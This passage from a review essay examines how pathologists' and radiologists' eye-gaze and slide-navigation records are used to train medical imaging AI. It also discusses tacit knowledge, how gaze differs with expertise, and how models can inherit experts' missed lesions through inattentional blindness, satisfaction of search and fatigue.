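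All the models did worse at the second hospital, and PEAN's accuracy fell least. One condition, seborrhoeic keratosis, explains most of this difference, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that gaze helps a model cope with unfamiliar slides. Seborrhoeic keratosis accounts for 70% of the first hospital's test slides and only 14% of the second's. With CONCH, HSL recognised 96% of these growths at the first hospital and 48% at the second, while PEAN went from 99% to 84%. PEAN's overall lead at the second hospital is about 110 slides, 104 of them from seborrhoeic keratosis. PEAN did worse than HSL on squamous cell carcinoma. On the second hospital's melanomas, PEAN recognised 40% with ResNet50, compared with 55% for HSL, but 88% with CONCH, compared with 81% for HSL.

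A smaller test avoids the problem of uneven numbers. The team collected 100 slides from each of two further institutions, 20 for each condition. PEAN classified 94% of the slides correctly at the first institution and 96% at the second, compared with 90% and 92% for HSL. PEAN's lead is consistent but amounts to only four slides at each institution.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of gaze, because PEAN also has a different architecture from the baselines. A shuffled-gaze control would help, as would training PEAN with the same expertise value throughout. In the closest existing test, the team used gaze for only 30% of the training data and just the diagnoses for the rest. Accuracy with CONCH fell to 93.1% at the first hospital and 86.5% at the second, about the same as HSL. That suggests the gaze recordings contribute, although the two-stage training may also have lowered the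 scores.

PEAN also improved when trained on several pathologists' recordings. Using roughly 550 slides that all five pathologists had read, the team trained one model on each pathologist's recordings and another on all five sets together. The combined model reached 92.0% at the first hospital and 74.7% at the second, beating the best single-reader model by 1.5 and 2.4 points. The preprint attributes the gain to the pathologists' different experience. PEAN treats gaze as a sign of interest, not a diagnosis, so two readers who disagree about a region can still both raise its value. But the combined model had five times as many recordings, and five readings by one pathologist might have helped almost as much by averaging out noise.

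Gaze data did not make up for a very small training set. With 30 slides per condition, PEAN scored 89.3% at the first hospital and 66.0% at the second, though it still beat HSL by two to three points.

### Fixations as labels

PEAN uses gaze alongside a diagnosis for each slide. Two simpler systems use fixations to label the tissue directly, which works only if most of the fixations fall on the target.

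The mitosis study discussed earlier, *Supporting Mitosis Detection AI Training with Inter-Observer Eye-Gaze Consistencies*, filters out stray fixations by combining gaze data from several viewers. Fourteen lay participants who had passed a screening test counted dividing cells in 800 small images of brain tumour tissue. Software added their gaze points into one map per image and deleted everything below a threshold that rose with the number of viewers. It also deleted very small spots, then used the centre of each remaining spot as a label. This keeps cells that most participants inspected and usually removes places where only one person paused.

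With three viewers, 32% of the labels marked a real dividing cell. With all 14 the figure was 68%, and the labels covered 86% of the dividing cells. A crude alternative did almost as well by this measure. The stain turns dividing cells brown, and labelling every brown spot gave an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for gaze. The difference was larger after training, when the researchers tested networks on a slide from another patient:

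| Labels used in training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Brown colour | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Gaze of 14 viewers | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Pathologists' annotations | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The colour labels probably did worse because they consistently mark brown debris, which a network can learn to mistake for dividing cells, while stray fixations are more random. The network trained on gaze was nearly as precise as the one trained on pathologists' annotations, but it missed about 40 more of the slide's 380 dividing cells.

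The time saving also disappears once you count all the viewers. Each participant spent about 2.6 seconds looking at an image and about 10.3 seconds annotating one by hand. Fourteen viewings take 37 seconds in total, more than three times as long as a single annotation. Pooling is worthwhile mainly where several people would look at the same image anyway, which is uncommon in routine pathology. The images were also fixed in size, so the participants never had to find the right part of a slide.

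In their conference poster *Pathologists’ Routine Fixations Can Be Used to Supervise Lymph Node Deep Learning Models*, Ling, Thai and colleagues (2025) tested gaze labels from pathologists who did have to navigate. They recorded ten pathologists reading 60 CAMELYON16 slides, apparently the same readings as in PathoGaze1.0's first experiment. Their system, DeepPFNet, makes a gaze map of each slide that contains tumour and takes "tumour" patches from where the pathologists looked. It takes "benign" patches from anywhere in the tissue of tumour-free slides. The method therefore requires slides already labelled as containing tumour or not, but the tumour's location doesn't have to be marked.

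A network trained on these patches identified tumour with an F1 score of 0.84, significantly better than one trained on randomly chosen patches. Adding more slides improved it further. The benefit was much smaller when Ling and colleagues used the fixations to fine-tune a model already trained on slide diagnoses. F1 and AUC for classifying whole slides each rose by 0.01. As with chest X-rays, gaze seems to help more with finding the abnormality than with deciding whether the image contains one.

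The poster also reports that taking benign patches from the places where pathologists had looked on tumour-free slides raised sensitivity by 0.04 but lowered F1 by 0.06. The model became more likely to report tumour, although training on these patches might be expected to make it more cautious, since pathologists presumably stop at normal tissue that resembles cancer.

### Viewport logs as a substitute for gaze

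Viewport logs can be collected without an eye tracker, so researchers have tried to use them for the same purposes as gaze data. One study of 43 pathologists used the logs to predict where readers would look next.

Ling and colleagues compared the two kinds of record directly. Networks trained on patches from viewports scored an F1 of 0.68 and an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 and 0.93 for fixations. Lower scores are expected because a viewport around a small tumour also contains plenty of normal tissue, all labelled "tumour". The gap is much narrower in AUC than in F1. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on where the developers set the cut-off between tumour and benign, so a better cut-off might recover some of the difference in F1.

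Viewport logs can still train a useful model when the target is a larger region. *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns* (2024) converts viewing records of skin biopsies into heat maps and trains a network to find the diagnostically important areas. The network outperformed older methods based on colour and texture by 22% on F1 and 12% on overlap with the correct region. But those methods are weak baselines for a deep network, so the improvement cannot all be due to the viewing records.

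### Pathology-CoT: adding reasons to the route

A slide-navigation log records which regions a pathologist viewed but not why. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to add the reasons in *Pathology-CoT*, which later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. Their recorder runs alongside a standard slide viewer during ordinary work and reduces the log to simple commands for a model to inspect or glance at a particular region at a particular magnification. An AI model then drafts an explanation of why each region matters, and a person reviews the draft. Wang and colleagues report that this takes about a sixth of the usual annotation time.

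The resulting pairs of regions and reasons train an agent called Pathologist-o3, which proposes regions to examine and then reasons about them. Unlike PEAN's imitator, it learns from decisions about magnification. But the reasons in its training data are reconstructed, and a reviewer can confirm that a reason is medically sound without knowing whether the pathologist had it in mind at the time, particularly if the pathologist opened a region only to rule something out.

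Wang and colleagues tested the agent on finding cancer that had spread from the digestive tract to lymph nodes. They report a precision of 84.5%, a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 75.4%, better than OpenAI's o3 model. These three figures cannot describe the same set of cases. With 100% recall, the only errors are false positives, and a precision of 84.5% means that these are 15.5% of the positive answers. They would then be at most 15.5% of all cases, so accuracy would be at least 84.5%. The figures may refer to different units, such as regions and slides, and until that is clear they are weak evidence of how well the agent works.

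### PathStream: following the pathologist

*PathStream* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses viewport logs for a model that follows the screen as a pathologist navigates, rather than choosing where to look itself. The model describes the tissue only when something new appears and proposes a diagnosis at the end.

Five pathologists read 1,791 slides covering ten organs from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The slide viewer logged the viewport ten times a second, and Liao and colleagues turned each log into a video with one frame per second. This took little effort, but the pathologists then had to watch the videos, mark every frame that showed something new, and describe it. A typical reading had 22 such frames. They also wrote up their findings and diagnosis for every slide, and a sixth pathologist checked the diagnoses.

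Three terms in the training loss teach the model to produce text at the right moments, describe the tissue as the pathologists did, and reach the right diagnosis. A fourth term steers the model's attention while it writes the diagnosis. A language model compares each frame description with the pathologist's written findings, and the frames that match become the attention target. The fourth term is the KL divergence used earlier for gaze penalties with its arguments reversed, KL(A‖P), where A is the model's attention and P is the target.

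The target puts 90% of its weight on the matching frames and spreads the remaining 10% over all frames. Suppose a reading has ten frames of equal size, two of which match. The target is then 0.46 for each matching frame and 0.01 for each of the others. A model that attends equally to all ten frames has a divergence of 1.54, while one that attends only to a single matching frame has a divergence of 0.78. With the divergence taken in this order, the loss mainly penalizes attention to irrelevant frames, and overlooking a relevant frame adds less to it.

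The target comes entirely from text, not from dwell time. That may be sensible, because in a typical session only 18% of the described views matched anything in the written findings. Like radiologists, pathologists evidently spend much of a reading on views they never mention in their conclusions.

On 403 test readings, another language model scored PathStream's diagnoses 77.9 out of 100 for agreement with the reference. The best general-purpose model, which was not trained on these data, scored 31.0. The fairest comparison is with the same underlying model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored 62.8 after ordinary training on the same readings. Adding the attention term raised the score to 68.2, and a second round of training that emphasised the diagnosis raised it to 77.9. About a third of the 15-point improvement therefore came from steering attention and the rest from the second round, which the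 comparison model did not receive.

The written descriptions mattered more than either. When Liao and colleagues removed them from the training loss in the first round, the score fell from 68.2 to 34.5. PathStream's performance depends heavily on these annotations, which pathologists wrote after the reading, so PathStream is weak evidence that navigation can replace expert annotation.

PathStream's score fell to 72.9 on 83 slides from three other medical centres, and to 65.9 on 90 of PEAN's skin slides (its training data included no skin). But in every test a pathologist had already chosen the views, which narrows down the diagnosis before the model begins. A control could show the model an equal number of randomly chosen views. Another could replay a different pathologist's route over the same slide, but the main collection has only one route per slide. An assistant that relies on the pathologist's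 views may help when the pathologist sees a tumour and misjudges it, but if the pathologist never views the tumour, it is missing from the model's input too.

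## What gaze shows of knowledge experts cannot state

Radiologists and pathologists look at far more than they mention. Some of what they leave out may be expertise that they use but cannot put into words. Such expertise is usually called tacit knowledge, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

### Polanyi's X-ray student

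Polanyi's 1958 book *Personal Knowledge* describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first he sees little except the heart and ribs, and a radiologist's comments make no sense to him. He keeps looking at new cases while listening to the comments, and after some weeks he forgets about the ribs and begins to see the lungs. Eventually he sees scars, chronic infections and signs of acute disease.

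Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains such skills by distinguishing focal awareness of the thing a person is attending to from subsidiary awareness of the clues they rely on to recognise it. A radiologist attends to a pneumonia and relies on slight differences in shading. The knowledge is tacit to the extent that the radiologist can't say what those clues are. Jha, in *The Tacit-Explicit Connection*, quotes Polanyi's example of a psychiatrist who told his students that they had just seen a true epileptic seizure, but that he could not tell them how to recognise one.

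Polanyi thought that such clues can sometimes be identified. He cites experiments in which volunteers learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but could not say which ones. Once they knew, they could notice the syllables easily. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. The researchers detected the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times. An eye tracker might similarly record parts of a radiologist's search that the radiologist does not notice.

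But Polanyi also argued that "motion studies", which break a skill into separate movements, are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every movement still has to discover how to coordinate them. His argument also applies to eye-tracking recordings, which break looking into separate eye movements.

### The claim and the evidence it needs

Much gaze supervision is based on the claim that gaze contains diagnostic knowledge missing from labels, outlines and reports. This is true in a weak sense, since a recording shows checks of normal areas that the report omits, though the radiologist could have described them. The stronger claim is that gaze reveals knowledge that experts could not state even if asked.

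Jarodzka, Holmqvist and Gruber (2017), in *Eye tracking in Educational Science*, support the strong form by citing a review that found experts' gaze data often contain information the experts were unaware of. They call this a clear indicator of tacit knowledge. But the finding does not establish tacit knowledge, because people are generally unaware of where they look. In the experiment described at the start, volunteers who viewed ordinary scenes could not say where they had looked either, and their task required no special expertise.

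Researchers have looked for evidence that gaze differs with expertise, that a model can predict gaze, and that using gaze data improves diagnosis. Any one of these can be true without the others, and even all three together would not establish that gaze reveals knowledge experts cannot state.

### How gaze changes with experience

In the pilot study *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise* (Brunyé, Carney and colleagues, 2014), seven pathologists each read ten breast biopsies. Three were residents (doctors in specialist training), two worked in other branches of pathology, and two specialised in breast tissue. On every slide, an expert marked the region most important to the diagnosis, and software identified a distracting region that stood out for its colour, brightness or line orientation but had no diagnostic relevance. The table shows averages per slide.

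| Readers | Fixations on diagnostic region | Fixations on distracting region | Returns to distracting region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 9.7 | 2.8 | 1.40 |
| Other pathologists | 13.1 | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| Breast specialists | 9.7 | 1.6 | 0.52 |

Residents and specialists looked at the diagnostic region equally often, but residents were more easily distracted. When residents looked at both the diagnostic region and the distracting one, they reached the distracting one first 14 out of 17 times, compared with 2 out of 9 for specialists.

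The statistical support for these differences is weak. The significant results come from tests that treat every fixation as independent, although fixations by the same person are not. When Brunyé and colleagues compared viewing times with each reader as one observation, they found no significant differences. Diagnostic accuracy did not vary with expertise, and neither kind of fixation significantly predicted it. With seven readers, though, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

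Jarodzka and colleagues summarise another experiment, from their own research, in which people at three levels of expertise looked at ten pathology slides for two seconds each. Novices diagnosed 38% correctly, intermediates 87% and experts 85%. Intermediates and experts were similarly accurate but looked at the slides differently. Experts' fixations were close together at first, then spread out as they checked the rest of the slide (their dispersion score rose from 135 to 167). Intermediates' scores fell from 192 to 165. The review describes the intermediates as inspecting the relevant area throughout, which is hard to reconcile with their more scattered start.

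The two groups were equally accurate but reached their answers in different ways, which is good evidence that gaze can contain information that a diagnosis doesn't. The difference in gaze was not entirely tacit, though, because it also showed in what people said afterwards. Experts talked about how typical a slide looked, while intermediates mentioned many possible diseases.

When the same research group let people pan and zoom, experts reached a decision in 86 seconds, intermediates in 110 and novices in 152. Experts also visited fewer of the diagnostically relevant areas, an average of 3.05, compared with 3.98 for intermediates and 4.05 for novices. This complicates gaze supervision, because an expert who stops after seeing enough to make the diagnosis may leave a less complete record of where the disease is than a beginner does.

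Speed is also the most consistent sign of expertise in radiology. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* draws on a review of 22 studies, ten of which found that experts took less time. Four found that experts made fewer fixations. Two found that experts covered more of the image, and two found that they covered less.

Visual search does not become steadily more uniform with training. In *New approaches to the analysis of eye movement behaviour across expertise*, Crowe, Gilchrist and Kent (2018) used ScanMatch, the alignment score described earlier, to compare the scanpaths of 35 people looking for tumours in brain MRI scans. The seven experts' scanpaths were the most similar to one another. The ten medical students had the least similar scanpaths, behind even the 18 undergraduates with no medical training. An older study found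 the same dip in consistency among trainee radiologists.

In every group, scanpaths were least alike when people missed a tumour. A tumour that everyone notices draws everyone's eyes to the same place, so some of the similarity among experts may come from finding the same tumours rather than from a shared method. In a study of people classifying how fish swim, the experts' scanpaths were slightly less alike than the students' (67% similarity versus 72%). In chest radiography, the strong agreement among Gaze-X's readers appeared only after smoothing.

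### Recognising experience from a recording

If experience changes gaze, software should be able to infer a reader's experience from a gaze recording. The 2025 *Discrimination* study split each chest X-ray reading into equal periods, laid a grid over the image, and counted the fixations in each square during each period. With three periods and a 3 × 3 grid, a reading becomes 27 counts that show roughly where and when the radiologist looked. Classifiers using these counts outperformed ones using conventional measures, such as total time and number of fixations, by an average of 6.9%.

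The first of its two experiments compared one faculty member with one resident, who read 55 images each. A classifier trained on two people may learn only to tell them apart, and could do as well with two equally experienced radiologists. The second experiment is more informative but still small, with four faculty members and four trainees who each read the same 27 images. To show that a classifier detects experience, researchers have to test it on people whose recordings were not used to train it.

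A much larger collection comes from Stony Brook University in New York. *Measuring and Predicting Where and When Pathologists Focus their Visual Attention* (Chakraborty, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,016 viewport trajectories from 43 pathologists at 11 institutions. The pathologists graded prostate cancer on 123 slides, using a web-based viewer on their own computers. The viewer logged the position and magnification of the screen view 20 times a second, without eye tracking. Readings lasted 95 seconds on average.

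In a 2024 study, the same group trained a model to work out a pathologist's level of expertise from these trajectories:

| Group | Pathologists | Trajectories | Expertise recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 18 | 329 | 75.3% |
| General pathologists | 15 | 158 | 56.1% |
| Prostate and urinary specialists | 10 | 529 | 77.2% |

The average accuracy across the three groups is 69.5%, about twice the 33.3% expected from guessing. General pathologists were the hardest to recognise, possibly because they fall between the other two groups in experience or because they supplied the fewest recordings. The specialists supplied about 53 trajectories each, enough for a model to learn individual habits. The accuracy is therefore strong evidence of a link with expertise only if the test readings came from pathologists who were not in the training data.

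Even a perfect classifier would not show what the experts know. Specialists might navigate differently because they understand the tissue better, or because they read prostate slides every day and have become quick with the viewer.

### Predicting pathologists' attention

Chakraborty and colleagues then used the recordings to predict where pathologists would look, with a two-stage model called the Pathologist Attention Transformer. Before the model runs, their software simplifies each trajectory by dividing the log into stretches of constant magnification and keeping only the points where the angle of movement and the time spent both exceed set thresholds.

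In the first stage, the model predicts a heat map of attention at each of several magnifications. In the second, it predicts the route one step at a time, starting at the centre of the slide. At each step, it predicts the next position and magnification from a memory that combines information from the views already visited with information about places not yet visited, then adds the new view to that memory. The predicted routes matched the pathologists' routes better than chance or the other models Chakraborty and colleagues tried. The researchers hope to use the system to show trainees where a specialist would look next.

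A simpler explanation for this success is that the model has learned to find tumours. Pathologists grading prostate cancer have to look at the cancer, so any system that can locate it will predict much of their attention. In an example from the paper, the predicted heat map and route closely match the tumour areas that a specialist marked. The specialist marked tumours on 22 of the slides, and researchers could use those outlines alone to predict attention as a baseline. Only the model's accuracy above this baseline could reflect something about pathologists' attention that the outlines leave out.

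### Whether expert gaze improves diagnosis

Some evidence that gaze can improve diagnosis comes from human learners. Crowe and colleagues cite experiments in which people found lung nodules better after seeing another person's eye movements, and one in which guiding novices along an expert's scanpath increased sensitivity and specificity. But Jarodzka and colleagues report that telling beginners to look where experts look does not necessarily improve their performance, because they may not understand why they should look there.

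Jarodzka's group supplies the reasons by making videos that show an expert's gaze while the expert explains the task aloud. In one experiment, students learned to classify how fish swim. One group saw the expert's gaze as a moving dot, another saw everything blurred except where the expert was looking, and a third heard only the explanation. On new videos, the dot group interpreted 74% correctly, the blurred group 69% and the explanation-only group 67%. The blurred group was fastest to look at the relevant parts of the fish, taking 1.2 seconds compared with 1.6 for the explanation-only group, so the students who found the right place soonest were not the ones who interpreted it best.

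In the dot group, gaze added to the spoken explanation, but it may only have shown which fin the expert was talking about. The experts were also experienced teachers who watched the task before recording and then reviewed their own videos for clarity. Their eye movements were partly a form of pointing and may have differed from those in an ordinary search.

In the AI experiments described earlier, gaze improved localisation more reliably than diagnosis. Even where it improved diagnosis, the model may have learned only where the lesion was, which an outline would also have shown. Better diagnosis alone is therefore not evidence that gaze transferred tacit knowledge.

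### What fixations leave out

Some of what experts know may never show in their fixations. Jarodzka and colleagues report that expert chess players tend to look between the pieces, while novices look at each piece in turn. The experts use peripheral vision to take in several pieces at once. An expert's gaze map would therefore be brightest on empty squares, and a model trained to match it would learn to give weight to those squares. Radiologists also use peripheral vision, so the information they use does not always come from the centre of a fixation.

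A first overall impression is even harder to recover from gaze. The experts in the two-second slide study diagnosed 85% of slides correctly, although at about four fixations a second they had time for only about eight per slide. According to a common theory of radiological search, readers form a quick impression of the whole image and then search it in detail. If so, many fixations show where an expert checked a suspicion but not what prompted it.

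Attention can also move without the eyes. In a standard experiment, volunteers keep looking at a central mark but respond faster to a target that appears where they have been told to expect it. A radiologist may similarly look at the edge of the heart while thinking about the lung beside it. A reader's eyes can also land on a nodule without any sign that the reader noticed it, as in the recognition errors described at the start.

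Finally, one fixation can have several meanings. A radiologist who looks at the end of a rib for half a second may suspect a nodule there, be comparing it with a doubtful spot elsewhere, or always look there. A model should treat the rib end as a possible abnormality in the first case and as normal anatomy in the second, and it may have little to learn from the third.

### Inferring what the radiologist was looking for

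*Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* tries to remove some of this ambiguity. Its model, RadGazeIntent, takes an X-ray and a sequence of fixations and predicts which one or more of 13 findings the radiologist was looking for during each fixation.

No one asked the radiologists what they were looking for. The researchers made the labels from the dictated reports in EGD-CXR and REFLACX, using software to identify the finding in each sentence. They did this under three assumptions about how radiologists search:

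- **Exploration.** A fixation counts towards a finding if it happens before the end of a sentence that mentions the finding.
- **Checklist.** A fixation counts only if it falls within a time window for the finding, which the researchers set using the filtering rules from GazeSearch.
- **Hybrid.** The checklist rule applies, but fixations from the first second also count, as part of an initial scan.

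Suppose a radiologist finishes a sentence about an enlarged heart at 10 seconds and one about a left effusion at 14 seconds. Under the exploration rule, a fixation at 3 seconds counts towards both findings, wherever it lands. A fixation at 12 seconds counts only towards the effusion, even if the radiologist was looking at the heart.

RadGazeIntent reached F1 scores of 67% to 72% across the two datasets and three sets of labels. Replacing the image detail at each fixation with its coordinates lowered the score by about 12 points, and removing the order of the fixations lowered it by 4 to 5, so the model uses both what the radiologist looked at and in what order. However, it learns to reproduce a rule based on the timing of speech. If a radiologist silently checks the top of a lung for a pneumothorax, the labels don't record that purpose. Labels made from reports are therefore particularly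 unsuited to showing what reports leave out. The paper acknowledges that intention cannot be observed directly in eye-tracking data.

### A test for knowledge beyond labels

To test the strong claim, researchers would first have to give a model everything that experts can state. Each training image would need a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy or follow-up, outlines of every abnormality, a full report, and a list of the places the expert checked and found normal. The expert would also watch a replay of their gaze and explain it, as participants did in one of the fish studies, and researchers would add the explanation to the training data.

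The researchers would then train one version of the model without gaze data, one with the expert's gaze, one with gaze recorded on a different patient's image showing the same finding in the same place, and one with a novice's gaze on the same image. All four would diagnose new images without gaze data, and the reference standard would not depend on the experts who supplied the recordings.

If novice gaze helped the model as much as expert gaze, the benefit would come from something that doesn't require expertise, such as attention to visible features. If expert gaze recorded on another patient's image helped as much, the model would have learned a viewing routine or the usual location of the finding. If the expert's own gaze on the image clearly gave the best results, it would contain useful knowledge that the expert had left out even when asked to explain. That still wouldn't prove that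 the expert couldn't state it. Volunteers in the nonsense-syllable experiments named the wrong syllables when questioned, but could notice the right ones once these had been identified. An expert might likewise recognise a clue after researchers pointed it out.

The test set would have to be fairly large. Suppose the version trained on expert gaze is right on 4% of images that another version gets wrong, and wrong on 2% that the other gets right. Researchers would need about 1,200 test images for an 80% chance of detecting this two-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. Those images wouldn't need gaze recordings, so most of the expense would be in questioning experts about each training image.

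## How a model can inherit what experts miss

Gaze recordings capture experts' oversights as well as their skill. An inherited blind spot is an error that a model makes because the experts it learned from make it too. This can happen without eye tracking. If a radiologist overlooks a nodule and leaves it out of the report, a model trained on labels from reports learns to classify the image as clear. Gaze supervision adds other ways for a model to learn the same oversight, some of which work even when the diagnostic labels are correct.

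### From a missed lesion to a trained model

A region that nobody fixates on has a value near zero on the gaze map, so a mismatch penalty steers the model away from it. Suppose an image has four regions, with a lesion in the fourth, and the radiologist spends 50%, 30% and 20% of the time on the other three. A model that gives the lesion 40% of its weight, and divides the rest as the radiologist did, has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the gaze map. If attending to the lesion also raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the classification loss falls by 0.41. With the penalty weight λ at 0.3, the penalty adds only 0.15 to the loss, so training favours attending to the lesion. With λ at 1, it adds 0.51, and training favours ignoring the lesion. If the label comes from the report that missed the lesion, both parts of the loss push the model away from it for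 any λ.

A single image in which a reader missed a lesion does little harm, because a network learns from many readings. If the misses are scattered at random, other readers' fixations on similar lesions will outweigh them. However, the network can learn to ignore a type of lesion, or a part of the image, that readers regularly overlook.

Methods that rely on dictation provide no target for a lesion that the reader fixated but did not report. A loss like the one used by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues may even provide a negative target, because it rewards low scores away from the gaze associated with a reported finding. If an X-ray contains two nodules and the radiologist mentions only one, training with this loss lowers the score at the other, unless the radiologist also looked there in the same few seconds.

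When a pathologist misses a tumour, a slide model trained on their gaze can learn to make false positives. DeepPFNet labels the regions pathologists looked at on tumour slides as tumour. If a pathologist never found the tumour, the normal tissue they looked at is still labelled as tumour, and the network learns to call normal tissue cancer.

When most readers miss the same lesion, a majority vote leaves it out of the reference standard. Suppose five readers each miss 20 of 100 lesions. If their misses are independent, a majority will miss about six of the lesions. Now suppose that ten of the lesions are so difficult that each reader has a 90% chance of missing each one, while readers still miss 20 lesions on average. The vote then leaves out about 11 lesions, ten of them difficult ones. A model scored against this vote does better if it misses the difficult lesions, because each one it finds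 counts as a false alarm.

### What gaze retains of 20 missed lesions

Suppose again that readers miss 20 of 100 lesions, and that the classic shares in Brunyé and colleagues' review apply. The readers never fixated six of the lesions, fixated five without recognising them, and considered and dismissed nine. The two kinds of gaze map treat them as follows:

| Type of miss | Lesions | Map of the whole reading | Map tied to dictation |
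|---|---|---|---|
| Never fixated | 6 | Near zero | No target |
| Fixated for under 600 ms | 5 | Weak | No target |
| Fixated for longer | 9 | Strong | No target |

The recording could therefore point to as many as 14 of the 20 missed lesions, but it can't distinguish them from normal anatomy, which readers also fixate without mentioning. Telling them apart takes an independent label, such as a biopsy result or a later scan. The number also depends on the setting. Manning, Ethell and Donovan's four radiologists fixated every nodule they missed, and at that rate the number would be 20. It would be lower for CT readers who never look at most of the lung.

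Dwell time alone may not separate missed lesions from normal tissue very well. In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) tracked six experienced radiologists searching 18 chest CT scans. Half the scans were normal, and the rest contained 16 nodules in all. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules. They looked at the missed ones for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 for normal tissue (p = 0.005), and their pupils were slightly larger when they looked at the missed nodules. The 53-millisecond difference is a fraction of one fixation, probably too small to flag an individual nodule.

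DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that radiologists can detect nodules without being conscious of them, and that this ability comes from training. Six people with no medical background showed no significant difference (197 versus 180 milliseconds). With so few people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

### Looking for one thing and missing another

People often fail to notice something fully visible but unexpected when they are concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested it by asking 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

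Later studies also found low noticing rates. The table draws on a review by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Inattentional blindness in medicine*:

| Participants | Images | Unexpected item | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Chest CT | Gorilla | 4 of 24 |
| People without medical training | Chest CT | Gorilla | 0 of 25 |
| Chiropractic students | X-rays | Gorilla, at three densities | 5 to 10 of 51 |
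| Anaesthetists and residents | Chest X-ray | Gorilla's head in the heart shadow | 34 of 699 |
| Radiologists | Chest CT | Breast mass | 17 of 50 |
| The same radiologists | The same scan | Swollen lymph nodes | 35 of 50 |

Hults and colleagues argue that many such studies do not strictly demonstrate inattentional blindness. For a clean test, the object must be unexpected, the task must not require finding it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly. The chiropractic students were shown all three gorillas, so anyone who spotted one could look for the others. The anaesthetists answered an online survey that only invited comments on the final case. In the last experiment, one scan contained both abnormalities, so noticing one could have affected the search for the other.

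The breast mass matters most for gaze supervision because it is a real finding that a patient would want reported. Hults and colleagues suggest that radiologists missed it so often because they were searching for nodules inside the chest wall and the mass lay outside it. If so, little of the gaze recorded during a nodule search would fall on the breast, and a model trained on many such recordings could learn to disregard that area. Data cleaning can make this worse. For example, Glöckler and Ropinski's box around the heart and lungs could exclude the gaze of a reader who did look at the mass.

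Using more experienced readers might not solve the problem, since neither years of experience nor the number of scans read per week predicted who noticed the abnormalities. Asking readers afterwards might not help either. Imaging Technology News (2020) quotes Williams, who ran the experiment, as saying that many of the radiologists seemed surprised they had missed something.

Searching a region more thoroughly does not guarantee finding more there. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, doctors read abdominal CT scans after hearing that the patients were donating a liver or a kidney. They searched the named organ more thoroughly than the other but did not find significantly more abnormalities in it. On average, they found 44% of the abnormalities.

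### Stopping after the first finding

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another in the same image. The effect is called satisfaction of search, after an early theory that readers become satisfied and stop looking. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that the effect can account for up to a third of certain reading errors. The paper also describes two rival theories. Readers may start searching for things that resemble the first finding, or the first finding may use up attention and memory that readers need to detect the second.

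The clearest recent evidence for early stopping comes from an experiment without medical images. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked people to find semi-transparent faces, some easy to see and others hard, in pictures of forests, allowing an average of 30 seconds per picture. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% of the hard faces when they appeared alone, but only 50.0% when the picture also contained an easy one. The radiologists spent 31.9 seconds on pictures where they missed a lone hard face, but only 21.4 seconds, including the time to report the easy face, on pictures where they found the easy face and missed the hard one.

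Sixty people without radiology training showed a smaller drop, from 58.3% to 48.1%. Among them, those who stopped searching sooner after finding an easy face tended to show a larger effect (r = −0.32). The study had far fewer radiologists than the 40 people Hollingworth and colleagues had calculated they needed, and radiologists may search forest images differently from chest images.

Research on actual chest X-rays points to a different mechanism. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 images twice, once with an artificial nodule added. The nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but did not change how accurately they distinguished those abnormalities from normal anatomy or how long they looked. The results of an older CT study fell between the two. Adding a nodule left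 total reading time about the same, but readers spent about 12 seconds less on the slices without it.

What a gaze-trained model can recover depends on why the reader missed the lesion. A reader who stops searching early may never fixate a second lesion, and the gaze map will then be blank there. If the reader sees the lesion but hesitates to report it, a gaze map of the whole reading would still include those fixations. A map limited to fixations matched with dictated findings omits the lesion in both cases.

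### Fatigue and rare disease

Tired readers make more errors and search less efficiently. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 20 radiologists and 20 residents looked for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays before and after a day's clinical work. Their AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Krupinski notes that eye tracking on a subset of the images showed that late-day readers took longer to reach the fractures, whether or not they reported them.

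Experience gives some protection against fatigue. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites a study in which residents found fewer lung nodules on CT after a day of reading, while senior radiologists did as well as before. But after an overnight shift, senior radiologists' eye movements on bone X-rays looked more like those of rested residents. A model trained on such recordings would learn a less expert search, and no one could tell this from the reader's job title.

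Readers also miss more when disease is rare. Brunyé and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people detected about 93% of targets that appeared in half the images, but only 70% of those that appeared in 1%. Another study found the same pattern among medical readers, who missed cases much more often when researchers slipped them into ordinary clinical work. Cancer appears in 1% or fewer of screening mammograms. In EGD-CXR, by contrast, about two thirds of the patients had pneumonia or heart failure, so its recordings may contain fewer misses than recordings of routine hospital work would. Recording gaze during routine work would be cheaper but would probably capture more misses.

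### Information that expert grades leave out

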